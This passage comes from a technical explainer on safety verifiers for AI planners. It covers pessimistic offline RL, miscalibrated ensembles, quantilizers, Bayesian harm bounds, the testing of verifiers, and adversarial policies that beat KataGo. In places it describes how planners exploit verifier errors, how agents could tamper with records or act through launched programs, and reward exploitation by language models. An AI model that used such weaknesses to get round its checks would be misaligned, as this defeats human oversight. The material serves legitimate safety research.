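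The proof requires the penalty to cover the real error even for actions that never appear in the recordings, so the recordings can't be used to check that it does. A weight large enough for the proof can also be impractical. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, one version of the proof sets $\lambda$ at 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 would cancel almost all the reward a step could earn.

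In practice, Yu and colleagues chose the weight by hand. For $u$ they used the largest noise level that any network in the ensemble predicted, rather than the disagreement between networks. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

MOPO still scored higher than MBPO, the method it builds on, on 11 of 12 sets of recordings of simulated robots, though some of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. It also learned to make a simulated half-cheetah jump while running, using only recordings of it running. This earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO and 1,809 for the best recorded attempt.

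The exception shows that pessimism can hurt performance. One set of recordings came partly from an expert controlling a one-legged hopping robot. On a scale where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100, MOPO scored 24, MBPO scored 56, and an agent that imitated the recordings scored 112.

A builder can also replace the penalty with a hard limit. MOReL, a method from the same year, ends an imagined trajectory once the uncertainty passes a threshold. Yu and colleagues prefer a penalty because it lets the agent take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states. That is reasonable when the aim is a high reward, but a single uncertain step may cause irreversible harm.

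Researchers have not settled how much pessimism to apply. According to *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), penalty weights need careful tuning and can restrict later exploration, so its method produces policies with different levels of caution. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) drops the penalty and optimises average performance over the ensemble. An average can work for a task score, but a safety check based on it may pass a plan even when one network in five predicts disaster.

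Caution in training may not last either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training language models more conservatively on recorded data can make them exploit a flawed reward more when they later learn from new attempts. The paper studied training rather than plan checking, but its result is a reason to keep checking plans after training.

### When the networks are wrong together

The networks in an ensemble learn from the same data, and they often share most of their layers. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) used a MOPO-style penalty to train walking policies for real robots. Its system, RWM-U, measures uncertainty by how much five predictors disagree. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) tested the released version of RWM-U on simulated recordings of a four-legged robot.

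Over 100 steps, or two seconds of walking, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. Part of this correlation arises because both grow as a prediction gets longer. When Singh compared predictions within the same trajectory and at the same depth, the correlation was 0.42.

Disagreement greatly underestimated the error. If it measured the error correctly, about 68% of outcomes would fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 100 steps, only 4.6% did. MOPO's guarantee requires a penalty at least as large as the error, so ranking errors well is not enough.

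Singh's audit found several causes. The five predictors share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in how they use the same internal state. After each step, the released code also gives all five the average of their predictions, which keeps them from diverging. Letting each predictor continue from its own output raised coverage from 4.6% to 33%.

Training the networks separately also helped, but not enough. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, found that an ensemble of separately trained networks was about twice as well calibrated at 100 steps as one with shared layers, but still covered only 15% of outcomes.

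A larger penalty weight can't fully correct the problem. To cover 68% of outcomes, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single weight suits every prediction length. A separate multiplier for each length brought the coverage close to 68%, but large errors were still more common than the corrected estimate implied.

Too large a penalty caused a different failure. In some simulators whose predictors disagreed more, the penalty led policies to end their imagined episodes immediately, probably because each extra step added more penalty than reward. Ending early may be a good fallback for a computer agent, but for a walking robot it can mean falling over.

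The ranking can also fail when a planner tries unusual actions. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, compared five predictors built on one frozen image encoder. Their disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the prediction error for actions similar to a trained agent's, but only 0.03, indistinguishable from zero, for random actions. The cross-entropy method often starts with random actions, so disagreement may be least useful in the first rounds of a search. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement can also fall over long predictions while the real error grows.

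Panels of language models can also share blind spots, which matters if a builder uses one to judge simulated outcomes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If judges of plans behave similarly, letting any one of them veto a plan would catch more harm than a majority vote but also reject more safe plans.

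Even a perfect ensemble of world models measures only the uncertainty of the prediction. To detect flaws in the score, the builder would also need an ensemble of verifiers that differ in their training data or measures of success.

### Penalising unfamiliar plans

A planner can also avoid prediction errors by staying close to past experience. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, trained a network to remove random noise from short stretches of recorded states and actions. Given a familiar stretch without noise, the network changes it very little. If the stretch is unfamiliar, the network tends to change it more, towards something it has seen. The planner maximises

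$$\hat{R}(a) - \alpha \sum_{t} \big\| g(x_t) - x_t \big\|^2$$

where $x_t$ is a stretch of the imagined trajectory, $g(x_t)$ is the network's corrected version, and $\alpha$ is a weight.

In one example, Boney and colleagues planned valve settings for a simulated chemical reactor. Without the penalty, the planner chose abrupt changes that scored well in the learned model but pushed the pressure in the simulator itself above the limit.

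Another test used half-cheetah, with three trained PETS models and five episodes each. With the cross-entropy method, the average return rose from 10,955 without the penalty to 12,967 with it. The standard deviations were around 3,000, so this gain is uncertain. The difference was much clearer with a stronger search method that follows the gradient of the predicted reward. That method failed completely without the penalty and earned 12,796 with it.

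Boney and colleagues argue that this network is hard for a planner to exploit because it learns which direction leads back to familiar data, instead of assigning a probability to each trajectory. Tian and colleagues' results in the previous section are less encouraging, but that study used different measures of unfamiliarity and applied them after the search rather than during it.

Unfamiliarity, measured as distance from the training data, also seems to be a weaker sign of error than disagreement. When Vakalis tested both on two other types of world model, disagreement had rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.42 with the error, compared with 0.52 and 0.14 for distance. A combined score had worked slightly better than disagreement on the first type of model, but it worked slightly worse on both of the others.

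The penalty makes the planner miss good plans that differ from past experience. It also keeps plans safe only if that experience was safe. If the recordings show people reaching straight through the glasses, that plan is familiar and gets no penalty.

### Stopping the search early

The failure of the stronger search method in Boney's experiment suggests that searching less is a simpler precaution, one that needs no extra network and saves computing time. Stopping the search at the best round helped on the Wall task, but Tian and colleagues found that round by carrying out the plan after every round, which a builder can do only in tests.

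Comparing only a few plans can give a firmer guarantee if they come from a source that is usually safe, such as a model that imitates careful people. Suppose that one such plan in 10,000 is harmful. If the planner draws 100 plans and picks the one with the best score, the choice can be harmful only if at least one of the 100 was. The chance of that is

$$1 - 0.9999^{100} \approx 1\%$$

This holds even if the verifier always prefers the harmful plan, but not for the usual cross-entropy method, because the previous scores shift the distributions that each new round draws plans from.

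### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a general rule. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Taylor's proposal with the example of an agent that trades stocks regardless of whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, a quantilizer, ranks ordinary plans by their scores, keeps the top fraction $q$, and picks one of those at random instead of searching for the highest score.

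Let $D(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ under the base distribution, which is the source of ordinary plans. The quantilizer discards some plans and divides the probabilities of the rest by $q$, so that they add up to one again. Its probability of choosing any plan is therefore at most $D(a)/q$. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that plan $a$ causes, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,h(a)$$

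where $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's probability of choosing plan $a$. The expected harm is at most $1/q$ times that of the base distribution. With a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and $q = 0.01$, the chance of harm is at most 1%. It reaches 1% only if every harmful plan is in the top 1%, which could happen if the harmful plans are the ones that exploit the verifier.

The proof doesn't require anyone to define or detect the harm. But as $q$ gets smaller, each increase in risk raises the planner's expected score by less. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary plans follow a bell curve.

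| Fraction kept, $q$ | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Upper limit on harm, if the base rate is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 100% |

Going from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the average score by only 0.7 standard deviations but allows ten times as much harm. The real benefit may be even smaller, because some of the top-scoring plans are overrated.

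The guarantee depends on how safe the base distribution is. If an imitation model proposes something disastrous in one of every 1,000 plans, perhaps because it copies people imperfectly, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could do so in one of every ten. Random motor commands are an especially poor base distribution for a robot near glassware. At the other extreme, a model that predicts almost exactly what one person would do gives the quantilizer hardly any alternatives to choose from.

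The same limit applies to good plans. If only one ordinary plan in a million contains a brilliant solution, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ picks it at most once in 10,000 attempts. This makes a quantilizer suitable for doing ordinary tasks somewhat better, but not for finding solutions that people would almost never think of. If ordinary plans can score well only by doing harm, keeping the top 1% selects the harmful ones.

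Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee too. If an agent quantilizes each of three decisions separately with $q = 0.01$, some sequences of actions can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole plan once limits the factor to 100, but the agent then can't replan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions by adding a penalty to the reward. For problems with a finite number of states, it gives an algorithm whose running time doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

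### Guaranteed safe AI

A quantilizer's limit depends on how often ordinary plans cause harm, and is the same whichever plan it picks. A verifier would ideally give a separate limit for each plan. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which aims to do this with three parts. A world model describes how the world may respond, a safety specification defines which outcomes are unacceptable, and a verifier checks whether an action or policy would violate the specification. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of a violation rather than a proof that none will happen.

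*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024; published at a conference in 2025) develops one possible verifier. It uses many theories, each a possible world model that predicts the probability of harm. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which the verifier updates as data arrive to get the theory's posterior probability.

Suppose that three theories remain plausible, and the agent proposes an action.

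| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.007 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | **0.060** |

The average probability of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is the sum of the products, 0.077, so a verifier with a limit of 0.1 would allow the action. The cautious method instead uses the probability of harm under the theory with the largest product. That probability is 0.6, so the verifier rejects the action.

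This is provably cautious enough once the true theory has the highest posterior, which eventually happens if all observations are independent and come from the same unchanging source. The cautious theory's posterior is then no higher than the true theory's, but its product of posterior and probability of harm is at least as large. Its probability of harm must therefore be at least as high as the true theory's.

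The theorem's guarantee holds only "eventually", and the theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. If theory 3 is true but has a posterior of only 0.01, and theory 1 has 0.79, the largest product belongs to theory 2, so the estimate is 0.05 although the real probability of harm is 0.6.

### When the data change

An agent's observations are not independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. Bengio and colleagues therefore prove a second bound that doesn't assume independence. The system sorts the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all the more probable ones. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the system keeps all three theories in the table and the estimate is 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it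 drops theory 3 and the estimate is 0.05.

The bound works because data rarely provide strong evidence against the true theory. For any $\delta$, the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls below $\delta$ times its prior is at most $\delta$. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the system keeps the true theory at every step. As long as it does, its estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the real probability.

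This bound can require extreme caution. If 1,024 theories start out equally probable and the builder wants the bound to hold with 95% probability, $\alpha$ must be below about 1 in 20,000. Any theory with a posterior probability above that level can block an action.

### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both methods in a simulation with that many theories. An agent chooses among ten arms of a slot machine. Each arm has ten known features, and an unknown list of ten zeros and ones determines which features raise the payout. An episode lasts up to 25 turns, and the machine explodes if a payout is too high. The agent is therefore drawn towards the most dangerous arms, as an agent might be if profit conflicted with safety.

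The experiment compared the two cautious methods with a verifier that uses the average probability of harm and one that uses the true theory, running 10,000 episodes per setting. The second cautious method's results depended heavily on $\alpha$. At low values, it prevented most explosions but rejected nearly every action, so the agent got little reward. At high values, it usually underestimated the harm from dangerous actions, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as the verifier that uses the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first method was about as cautious as the second with a low $\alpha$, although the data violated its assumption of independence.

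The experiment therefore shows that the method can be cautious, but doesn't show that it balances safety and usefulness better than averaging. Even the verifier that was given the true theory allowed many explosions when its limit was 0.1, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% risk over an episode.

### If the true theory is missing

Both bounds assume that the true theory is among those the system considers. This is certain for the slot machine because the researchers listed every possibility, but no one can do that for a kitchen or a computer network.

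Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. A system considers only two theories about a coin, one that favours heads and one that favours tails by the same amount. If the coin is fair, the system never settles on either theory. It becomes almost certain of one, then of the other, again and again, however much data it receives.

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the proposal, argues that this assumption restates the original problem. Someone would have to check that the system can model the world well enough to predict harm before knowing that the true theory is included, and a working safety guarantee was supposed to make that check unnecessary. The critique also says that the guarantee fails entirely if the assumption is false.

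That last point is a little too strong, because Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the system still settles on the theories that come closest to predicting the observations. But a theory can predict ordinary observations well and still be wrong about a rare accident, so this result does little to ensure safety. A verifier needs at least one remaining theory that predicts as much harm as the action would really cause, which is a weaker requirement than having the true theory. But the proof doesn't show that the system will keep such a theory if its other predictions are wrong.

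An ensemble can serve as a rough version of this method, one that treats each network as a theory and uses the most pessimistic score. The same weakness is more obvious here, because five networks trained on the same recordings cover very few of the ways the world might work.

The system also has to learn what counts as harm. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the system keeps both, and it can use the first theory to flag a plan to tamper with the records, provided that tampering counts as harm under that theory. This would help with the vault and the fake picture of the diamond. But the system has to prevent tampering from succeeding even once, because the false records would then count as evidence against the correct theory.

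The exact calculations are impossible with a realistic number of theories, so neural networks would have to estimate the posteriors and search for the cautious theory. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power could make these estimates more accurate, which would make AI systems safer as they grow. LawZero, where Bengio works, builds on this hope in a safety case covered in a later section. More computing power may also help the agent find plans whose risk the estimator underestimates, and Bengio lists preventing this as an open problem.

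## Testing a verifier before relying on it

The guarantees in the previous section depend on conditions that a builder can rarely check, so someone still has to measure how well a finished verifier works. The agent's overall success rate is a poor measure because it also depends on the world model, the search and the replanning. A better procedure adds these parts one at a time:

1. Carry out a varied set of plans and have the verifier score the real outcomes. Mistakes here come from the proxy or from the verifier's training.
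2. Have the verifier score the imagined outcomes of the same plans. Extra mistakes come from the world model.
3. Repeat both measurements on plans that the planner's own search has selected, since these are the ones most likely to exploit errors.
4. Run the whole agent, with replanning and any fallback.

Suppose a detector of broken glasses misses 1 of 100 breakages in real recordings, 8 of 100 in a world model's predictions of the same actions, and 40 of 100 in predictions for harmful plans found by a search. The detector itself is fairly good, but the world model's predictions don't show some breakages clearly, and the search finds plans where this happens. The builder should also count the harmless plans that the verifier rejects, because a verifier can avoid every false accept by rejecting all plans.

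### Normalised regret

Zhang and Li made most of these measurements on JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two world models that share an image encoder. In each of 144 episodes per task, they collected 64 candidate plans from each of four sources: recordings of other runs, simple hand-built action sequences, and the first and last rounds of a small search. They ran every plan in the simulator from the same starting state.

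The true cost $J$ of a plan is its final distance from the goal, divided by the largest distance that still counts as success. A plan therefore succeeds if its true cost is below 1. For episode $i$, let $\hat{c}_i$ be the plan with the best score, $J_i^*$ the lowest true cost among the candidates, and $\bar{J}_i$ their average true cost. The normalised regret is

$$\text{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \big(J_i(\hat{c}_i) - J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i \big(\bar{J}_i - J_i^*\big)}$$

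Normalised regret is the verifier's total regret, or how much worse its choices were than the best available plans, divided by the total expected from random choices. A value above 1 is worse than chance. For example, if four plans have true costs of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 4, their average is 2. A verifier that picks the second plan has a regret of 1.0, compared with an average of 1.5 for a random pick, so its normalised regret is 0.67.

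With JEPA-WM, the results depended heavily on where the plans came from:

| Task | Recorded plans | Hand-built plans | First search round | Last search round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Push-T | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Wall | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| MetaWorld (reaching past a wall with a robot arm) | 1.99 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.94 |

On PointMaze and Push-T, regret was about twice as high on plans from the end of the search as on recorded plans, so a builder who tested only on recorded plans would have overestimated the verifier. On MetaWorld, recorded plans were the hardest case. They included a successful plan in 26% of episodes, but the score never ranked a successful plan first.

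A low regret doesn't prove that the score depends on the goal. Zhang and Li also scored each real outcome against the goal of the previous episode. For plans from the last search round on PointMaze, Push-T and Wall, regret rose to between 1.01 and 1.33, as it should. But for hand-built plans on Push-T, JEPA-WM's regret was 0.38 with the wrong goal and 0.36 with the right one, perhaps because some of those plans end badly whatever the goal. A test set therefore needs plans that are good for one goal and bad for another. A safety test needs actions that are safe in one scene and harmful in another, as in the pairs of maze scenes that Mootz and colleagues made.

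### Bad predictions or a bad proxy

In Zhang and Li's tests, replacing JEPA-WM's predictions with real outcomes cut last-round regret from 0.61 to 0.06 on PointMaze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on Push-T. A builder should therefore improve the world model first for PointMaze and the score first for Push-T, where latent distance is a poor proxy even when the predictions are exact.

*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on short MetaWorld tasks, using DINO-WM. The planner's cost function ranked a successful plan above a failing one 94% of the time when applied to real outcomes, but only 54% of the time, close to chance, when applied to predicted ones. In Zhang and Li's MetaWorld test, using real outcomes only reduced regret from 0.94 to 0.83. One likely reason is that none of the planner's candidate plans could reach the goal in the time allowed, whereas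 Jia and colleagues chose goals that a single plan could reach.

A planner can also fail because it never tried a good plan. To check this, Jia and colleagues took a plan known to succeed and scored it with the planner's cost function. If the plan scored better than every candidate they had recorded from the search, the search was at fault. Otherwise the cost function was at fault, because it ranked a candidate above a plan that works. On Push-T, the search was at fault in 29 of 34 failures with DINO-WM and 23 of 28 with JEPA-WM. On MetaWorld with DINO-WM, the cost function was at fault in all 67 failures.

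This diagnosis helps predict whether more search is worth trying. With DINO-WM, quadrupling the size of the search raised successes on Push-T from 62 to 70 out of 96, but on MetaWorld they fell from 45 to 43 out of 112. The contrast was less clear with JEPA-WM, where successes rose from 68 to 70 on Push-T and from 27 to 34 on MetaWorld, though the second increase could be chance. The diagnosis also depends on the model. When Jia and colleagues stored the Push-T models' numbers with less precision, most failures became scoring failures.

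Studies of the same task can disagree too. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) counts a wrong choice as a prediction failure if scoring the real outcomes instead of the predicted ones would have led to a nearly optimal choice. On Push-T, this happened in 61% of cases with LeWorldModel and 49% with DINO-WM. In the paper's development tests, proxy failures never exceeded 20% for any model and task. These results suggest that prediction is the problem on Push-T, while Zhang and Li's figures point to the proxy. The two studies used different checkpoints (saved versions of a trained model), candidates and measures, so both may be right about their own systems. A builder therefore has to repeat the test on the system that will be used.

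Lu and colleagues also trained the world models further, in 18 combinations of model, task and training method. Prediction error fell in all 18, but on the development tests the planner's choices clearly improved in only seven. They also shifted and rescaled the predicted costs to fit the true ones as closely as possible, then measured the remaining error. Reductions in this error had a rank correlation of 0.82 with improvement in the planner's choices, compared with 0.61 for reductions in ordinary prediction error. This measure suits a planner that only ranks plans, because adding the same amount to every cost doesn't change the order. It would be misleading for a verifier that vetoes plans above a risk limit, because if the world model underestimates every plan's risk by the same amount, the ranking is still correct but dangerous plans can pass.

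### What replanning hides

Zhang and Li's PointMaze results with JEPA-WM show how much a success rate can conceal:

| | Small search (320 plans) | Large search (9,000 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one final candidate succeeded | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| The top-scored final candidate succeeded | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| A random final candidate succeeded | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| The agent succeeded with a single plan | 61.8% | 77.1% |
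| The agent succeeded with replanning | 89.6% | 91.0% |

After the small search, choosing candidates by score worked much better than chance but still missed more than a third of the available successes. After the large search, it worked no better than chance among the final candidates, although the score had helped the search find them. With replanning, the agent succeeded about 90% of the time in both cases, so the two planners would seem equally good to someone who read only the last row.

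Replanning can make up for a bad proxy as well as a bad prediction, but it can't undo harm. A full test of a safety verifier should therefore count every harmful event during the run. Zhang and Li judged success only by the final state.

A verifier can also do better on a fixed set of plans but worse in use. Zhang and Li trained a replacement score for PointMaze that estimates how many steps separate a state from the goal. On a fixed set of candidate plans, the new score cut average regret from 2.64 to 1.33. But the agent succeeded in only 28 of 48 episodes when the new score chose among the planner's final candidates, and in 21 when it guided the whole search, compared with 33 under the planner's usual rule. This is partly because the fixed test counted the ball's speed as well as its position, while success in the task depended only on position.

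### Why more search helped in one study and hurt in another

Zhang and Li found that a wider search made single plans more successful, while Tian and colleagues found that a longer search made them less successful. Both groups tested on Wall, which gives the clearest comparison.

| | Zhang and Li | Tian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints | DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, both from the JEPA-WM release | DINO-WM from its original release, and JEPA-WM |
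| Searches | 5 rounds of 64 plans, or 30 rounds of 300 | Up to 60 rounds of 300 plans |
| Measure | Success of the final plan in two separate searches | Success of the current plan as the search continues |
| Success with DINO-WM | 16% → 65% | 56% after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, 28% after 60 |

The results are compatible. Zhang and Li's small search scored only 320 plans, whereas Tian and colleagues' search had scored 3,300 by its best round. If success rises at first and later falls, comparing one very small search with one large search may show only the rise.

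The checkpoints probably matter even more. The original DINO-WM was trained on the faulty position labels described earlier, and the search exploited the resulting error. Both groups also tested JEPA-WM with 30 rounds of 300 plans, and their single-plan success rates were close, at 74% and 71%.

Zhang and Li also changed the number of rounds and the number of plans per round together, whereas Tian and colleagues changed them separately. Tripling the plans per round raised success from 39% to 45%, which could be chance, while doubling the rounds lowered it to 28%.

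*CriticJEPA* (2026) describes a case between the two, in which a search follows the gradient of the predicted cost. The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps and then hardly changed. It was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90, while the predicted error kept falling.

A builder should therefore test several search sizes, including one larger than the agent will normally use. If the simulator allows it, the builder can also run the plan after every search round to see when the decline begins.

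### When a simulator's verdict counts

Most of these tests need a simulator, and developers already evaluate robots in learned ones. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists WorldGym, where a vision-language model scores simulated runs. It also lists tests of the Gemini Robotics control models in a simulator based on the video model Veo.

A learned simulator also makes prediction errors, so the builder has to test it before using it to judge a verifier. The simulator must not be the agent's own world model, because the test would then compare the model's predictions with themselves and find no errors.

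*Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) proposes five levels of evidence for simulators that generate video. A simulator has to pass each level before moving to the next.

| Level | Evidence required |
|---|---|
| L0 | The videos look realistic and stay coherent. |
| L1 | The simulated world responds to actions, and different actions have different results. |
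| L2 | Within stated conditions and a stated length of time, the responses match reality. The simulator detects and refuses other cases. |
| L3 | Developers can tell whether a failure came from the simulator or from the system under test. |
| L4 | Within the stated conditions, results in the simulator correlate with real results. |

Under this proposal, a verdict counts as evidence of safety only at L4 and only within the stated conditions. A verdict at L0 or L1 supports no safety claim.

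Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista and Epona, using 400 clips. Vista's videos were more realistic on two standard measures, but Epona followed actions better. Epona carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 54% of clips, compared with 33% for Vista and 12.5% by chance. Its average distance from the commanded path was 2.4 metres, compared with 4.6 for Vista.

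They then measured how long the average distance stayed within 1.8 metres, half the width of an American traffic lane. It did so for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. Both were poor at starting and stopping, which makes them especially unsuitable for testing a verifier meant to trigger emergency braking.

The comparison covers only L0, L1 and the time limit in L2. Even that limit measures agreement with the commanded path, not with a real car's motion. Oefinger and colleagues have not shown that the five levels are sufficient or in the right order. L4 may also be too weak a test for rare accidents. A simulator could predict which of two robots succeeds more often and still get every one-in-10,000 accident wrong, because such accidents hardly affect the correlation.

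### Training an adversary

Ordinary test cases may miss the inputs that defeat a verifier, so a builder should also train a system to look for them. This approach has uncovered weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Like MuZero, KataGo guides its tree search with a network that suggests moves and scores positions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by playing it against a fixed copy of KataGo. During its own search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, which required access to the network's outputs but not its weights. Training began against early versions of KataGo with little search and moved to stronger opponents as the adversary started to win.

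The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a fixed rule and trained a new adversary, which led KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. The new adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It still lost to amateur players, so it had learned to exploit KataGo rather than to play Go well.

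A planner uses the verifier's scores to decide what to try next, as the adversary used KataGo's outputs, so it could find a similar weakness. A planner isn't an opponent, though, and an ordinary search may never find one. KataGo's excellent average play did not reveal its weakness.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences. The first was to train KataGo on positions from the known attack. This version never lost to the original adversary. But after more training against it, using 8% as much compute as the defence, the adversary won 92% of games. Another adversary won 91% with an unrelated trick in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones.

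The second defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, still won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 42% even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, but the ring attack still worked.

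The defences gave partial protection, especially when KataGo searched more. But a version that withstands an old attack may still fail against a new one, so a builder who repairs a verifier should train a new adversary against the repaired version. The test report should also state how much computing power the adversary had, since a weak adversary's failure to find a flaw is little evidence that the verifier is sound.

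### How many trials are enough

Even a verifier that makes no false accepts in a test may have a dangerous error rate. If it wrongly passes a share $p$ of harmful plans, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no false accepts in $n$ harmful trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the rate at which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

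The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Harmful trials with no false accept | Upper limit on the false-accept rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An earlier example required a false-accept rate of no more than about one in 10,000. Establishing that takes about 30,000 harmful trials with no false accepts, or about 47,000 with one. Harmless trials don't count towards either total, so if only 1% of the test plans are harmful, the builder needs three million plans to get 30,000 harmful ones.

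The trials also have to be independent. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 scenes with 100 small variations each, and the verifier gives the same verdict on every variation of a scene. The test then contains only 300 independent trials, and the upper limit is 1% instead of 0.01%. Trials can also repeat by accident. In one of their tests, Zhang and Li found that 200 of the 750 starting points on each task repeated earlier ones, so they also calculated the results counting each distinct starting point once.

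The limit applies only to plans drawn the same way as the test plans. If the original Go adversary had lost 30,000 games in a row to the first defended version of KataGo, the calculated limit on its chance of winning would have been below 0.01%. That limit would have been correct for the original adversary, but the retrained one won 92% of its games.

A stronger search changes the plans in a similar way. To test for this, the builder should treat each complete search as one trial, starting from a situation in which harmful plans score well, and count how often the agent ends up with a harmful plan that the verifier passed. The robot arm's planner took 16 seconds to score 8,000 candidates, so 30,000 searches of that size would take about five and a half days on one graphics card. Finding out what the accepted plans really do would take longer. The result would hold only for that planner, world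 model and search size, so the builder would have to start the count again if the planner were later allowed to search for longer.

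## Whether a verifier can keep a highly capable agent safe

Most of the evidence so far comes from robots, games and office software, where a person can usually tell afterwards whether a plan went wrong. A harder question is whether a verifier could constrain an agent that plans much better than people do. The case for this rests on four premises:

1. The agent acts only on plans that score well.
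2. The score captures what people want.
3. The score stays accurate on every plan the agent can find.
4. The agent neither alters the verifier nor gets round it.

If all four are true, the agent carries out only plans that people would want. A builder with a more modest aim, such as preventing deaths, can relax two of them. The score then has to cover only that harm, and it may wrongly reject harmless plans as long as it never accepts a plan that causes that harm. The conclusion is also weaker, because the agent may still do other kinds of harm.

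The premise about accuracy gets harder to satisfy as agents improve. Let $F$ be the set of unacceptable plans that the verifier would pass, and $A$ the set of plans that the agent can find. The premise requires that no plan is in both sets:

$$F \cap A = \varnothing$$

A more capable agent can find more plans, so a verifier that was safe with a weaker agent can become unsafe without any change to it. Capability can also help, because a better world model makes fewer prediction errors, which removes some plans from $F$. But a better world model doesn't remove the plans that pass because of a poor proxy, like the one Zhang and Li found on Push-T.

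Builders have the most control over whether the agent acts only on plans that score well, but many current agents don't meet even this condition. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports LeCun's view that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that acting without predicting them "might be dangerous". Guards like SafePred add the missing check, but a capable agent can still act indirectly. If it writes and launches a program, the verifier may score the launch once, while the program takes thousands of actions. Either the verifier then has to predict everything the program will do, or the builder has to send the program's actions through the verifier too.

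### LeCun's fixed cost module

In a 2022 paper on autonomous machine intelligence, LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, proposed an agent with a built-in verifier. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) collects the paper's statements about the verifier in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

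The agent's cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is a fixed function that turns a current or predicted state into one number, a measure of the agent's "discomfort". A trainable critic learns to anticipate later intrinsic costs. The planner looks for actions that keep the total low:

$$C(\hat{s}) = \sum_i u_i\, c_i(\hat{s}) + V(\hat{s})$$

Here $c_i$ are the fixed terms, $u_i$ are their weights, and $V$ is the critic's estimate, which in this design is a cost rather than a reward.

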